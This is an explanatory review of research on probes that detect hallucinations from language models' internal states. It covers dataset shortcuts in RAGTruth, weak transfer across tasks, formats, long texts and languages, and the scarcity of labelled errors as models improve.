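A probe can score well on its own dataset without detecting errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked the hallucinations. The responses answer questions, summarise documents or turn structured data into text. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

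On RAGTruth, a rule that flags every data-to-text response without reading it has an AUROC of 0.712. SAPLMA scored 0.704 and a semantic entropy probe scored 0.714. Data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a logistic regression on the model's last layer recognised them perfectly. A hallucination probe could easily score well by recognising the task, because the AUROC for the whole dataset compares wrong responses from one task with correct responses from another. The researchers' own logistic regression for detecting hallucinations scored 0.795 on the whole dataset but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task.

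When they tested detectors trained on RAGTruth on SQuAD, the results were close to chance.

| Detector (Llama 2 7B) | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| Classifier on sparse autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |

The JSON cue cannot explain the whole failure, since a logistic regression trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering examples scored just 0.509 on SQuAD. But the test was harsh, because the researchers kept the layers that had worked best on RAGTruth as a whole, which may be the best ones for recognising the task. With those layers, the logistic regression scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even when trained and tested on the same RAGTruth task, so it had little predictive ability to carry over to SQuAD.

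Methods without a trained classifier can also transfer poorly if they have settings to tune. ReDeEP measures how much a model attends to the supplied text and how much its feedforward layers change the result. On Dolly, another set of responses based on supplied text, its AUROC for Llama 3 8B was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

### Better transfer between similar datasets

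The best transfer results come from TriLens, which reduces each layer to three entropies. Yang and colleagues trained it on each of their four datasets and tested it on the other three, which gives 12 train-test pairs. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Method | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 |

TriLens scored above 0.79 on every pair and lost less in transfer than the other methods. It also did not benefit from the shortcut in RAGTruth. Half the examples in each dataset were hallucinated, so recognising the dataset would not help predict the label.

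However, all four datasets contain factual questions in English, the kind of question on which Azizian and colleagues also found the best transfer. SAPLMA's average of 0.678 is well above the 0.552 it scored when trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, so the result depends on the datasets as well as the method.

It is also unclear which signal transferred. The best training set was SQuAD 2.0, with an average of 0.863 on the other three datasets, followed by HaluEval with 0.859. Neither dataset labels the model's own errors, so the signal they share might be that the model assigns the text low probability.

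### Effects of the signal, the probe and the training data

These studies differ in their inputs, classifiers and labels all at once, which makes it hard to tell why one probe transfers better than another. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these choices separately. They extracted 19 signals from five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and tested the signals on seven datasets. Three require short answers, two require a yes or no, and two are multiple-choice.

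The table shows AUROCs for linear probes. The first column averages all five models, and the other two are for Qwen3-8B.

| Signal | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token, last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
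| Internal Variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

Raw hidden states and attention did best on familiar data and worked fairly well on new datasets with the same answer format, but lost most of their value when the format changed. A probe trained on trivia may therefore work on science questions with short answers but fail on multiple-choice ones.

Internal Variance barely dropped. It consists of just three numbers: the entropy of the output probabilities and two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers. One of these, circular variance, compares the directions of the hidden states:

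$$V=1-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\frac{\bar h_\ell}{\lVert\bar h_\ell\rVert}\right\rVert.$$

Here $\bar h_\ell$ is the average hidden state over the answer's tokens at layer $\ell$. If these vectors point the same way at every layer, $V$ is 0. For two layers whose vectors are at right angles, the average of the two unit vectors has length 0.71, so $V$ is 0.29. A probe with three such inputs can memorise little about the topics or wording of its training questions.

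There are reasons to doubt the 0.746 figure, though. The other measure of variation between layers, a covariance determinant, had an AUROC of 0.529 on familiar data and 0.661 on new formats, and it would be strange for a signal to work better on unfamiliar questions. A probe with a single input learns little more than whether high values indicate right or wrong answers. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite rules, so a good transfer score can be partly luck. The transfer experiments also used only one random seed, and the signals ranked quite differently on Gemma 3 12B.

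The design of the probe mattered less than the signal. Small neural networks improved weak signals on familiar data but generally transferred worse than linear probes, probably because they fitted more peculiarities of the training set. More labels helped, but the gains were modest beyond 128 to 256 examples.

The quality of the labels had a clearer effect. For 100 answers to science questions, labels based on word overlap agreed with a person's judgement 55% of the time, while labels from a language model agreed 94% of the time. The language model's labels produced better probes. Prompts that asked for one sentence of reasoning usually produced worse probes than prompts that asked only for the answer. These experiments on labels and prompts tested the probes on familiar datasets, so they don't show whether the same choices improve transfer.

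A compromise is to keep the hidden state and add a few signals that mean the same thing on any dataset, which Ha and Vo call data-agnostic features. For multiple-choice questions, they added the four options' probabilities in descending order and the entropy of those probabilities. For short answers, they added the average and the highest token-level surprise and entropy. This improved transfer in most cases but made it worse in others. The probe received only four or five of these new inputs alongside 4,096 numbers from the hidden state, and in some of the failures it gave the new inputs too little weight. Keeping only the 300 most informative numbers from the hidden state did not reliably solve the problem.

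### From short answers to longer text

In a harder test, Srey and colleagues trained their probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets and applied them to longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. One language model split each text into single claims, and another judged whether each claim was true. For comparison, the researchers trained another probe on 256 claims from biographies. The table shows the average AUROC over eight sets of texts that neither probe was trained on.

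| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, trained on short answers | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Hidden state, trained on biographies | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Internal Variance, trained on short answers | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, no training | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

Token entropy did better than both hidden-state probes on all three models, although it needs no labels or access to hidden states. Earlier comparisons showed that hidden states provide information beyond output confidence when the training and test questions are alike, but that advantage disappeared here. Internal Variance scored about the same as token entropy, which is one of its three inputs, so entropy may account for most of Internal Variance's success on these texts.

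Even a probe trained on longer text did worse on kinds of text it was not trained on. For Qwen3-8B, the biography probe scored 0.782 on biographies like those it was trained on but averaged only 0.620 on the other texts. The exact scores are uncertain because the judging model had reference documents only for the original set of biographies. It labeled the other eight sets from its own knowledge, so some of its labels are probably wrong.

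### From one language to others

A change of language can reduce a probe's performance less than a change of task. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on French questions and tested it in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese without further training. The questions were translations of one another, so the subjects and the answer format stayed the same.

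The probe reads a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers and learns the weights itself. It gave the most weight to the middle layers, where earlier research found that models represent different languages in similar ways. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MKQA, a multilingual set of factual questions, using hidden states from the last token of the answer.

| Test language | AUROC, probe trained on French | AUROC, probe trained on the test language | ECE, probe trained on French |
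|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The ranking transferred almost fully to Spanish, which is closely related to French, and partly to Polish and English. Transfer was weakest for English, so the amount of English in the model's training data did not make up for its difference from French. Calibration error rose even for Spanish. A user could therefore rank Spanish answers with the French probe but would need some labelled Spanish answers to set a threshold.

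Kyriakou and colleagues obtained somewhat different results on questions from a multilingual version of MMLU. The probe trained on French scored 0.74 in Spanish, 0.75 in Polish and 0.72 in English, within 0.04 of the scores of probes trained on each of those languages. This is good evidence that some of the signal does not depend on the language, but the experiment doesn't show whether that signal would still be present if the language and the task both changed.

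### The supply of wrong answers

If transfer is unreliable, researchers can label answers from the task where the probe will be used. This requires more questions as models improve, because the probe can't learn what errors look like without examples of them. To collect 100 wrong answers, a researcher needs about 330 questions if the model fails on 30% of them, 2,000 if it fails on 5% and 10,000 if it fails on 1%.

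Having few false claims also makes testing less precise. In the longer texts, 95% of Gemma's 637 claims about books were correct, and only 29 were false. The standard errors of the AUROCs for books were between 0.04 and 0.06, compared with about 0.02 for the original biographies, where most claims were false. A difference of 0.05 in AUROC between two methods on books is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

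Researchers can find more errors by asking harder questions, but the probe must then transfer from hard questions to ordinary ones. It might learn to detect difficulty, which would not help with an easy question that the model gets wrong. Researchers could also collect errors by asking questions in another language. Qwen3-8B answered 26% of the MKQA questions correctly in English but 12% in Japanese. A probe trained on those errors would need to transfer between languages, which worked well only for some language pairs.

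Researchers can also create the failures artificially, as Azaria and Mitchell did with false statements and Slobodkin and colleagues did with unanswerable questions. This gives them as many examples as they want, however accurate the model is. But a probe trained on artificial failures may not work on natural ones. For example, the directions that Lavi and colleagues found with reading passages worked poorly on the real questions in CREPE.

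### Models and languages tested

The studies with transfer grids used models of about 4 to 13 billion parameters and almost always tested them in English. The largest model in any transfer test described here is Llama 3.3 70B. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe for it on trivia, and the probe worked well on questions about cities but not on arithmetic, so a larger model did not remove the gap between tasks. Only Kyriakou and colleagues tested transfer between languages, and their six languages include only one Asian language and no African language.

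None of these results covers a frontier model. The companies that run closed frontier models could repeat the tests on them. They would need to collect errors, which have become rare on standard questions, and to test the probe on long answers and unfamiliar tasks, where probes for smaller models have done worst.
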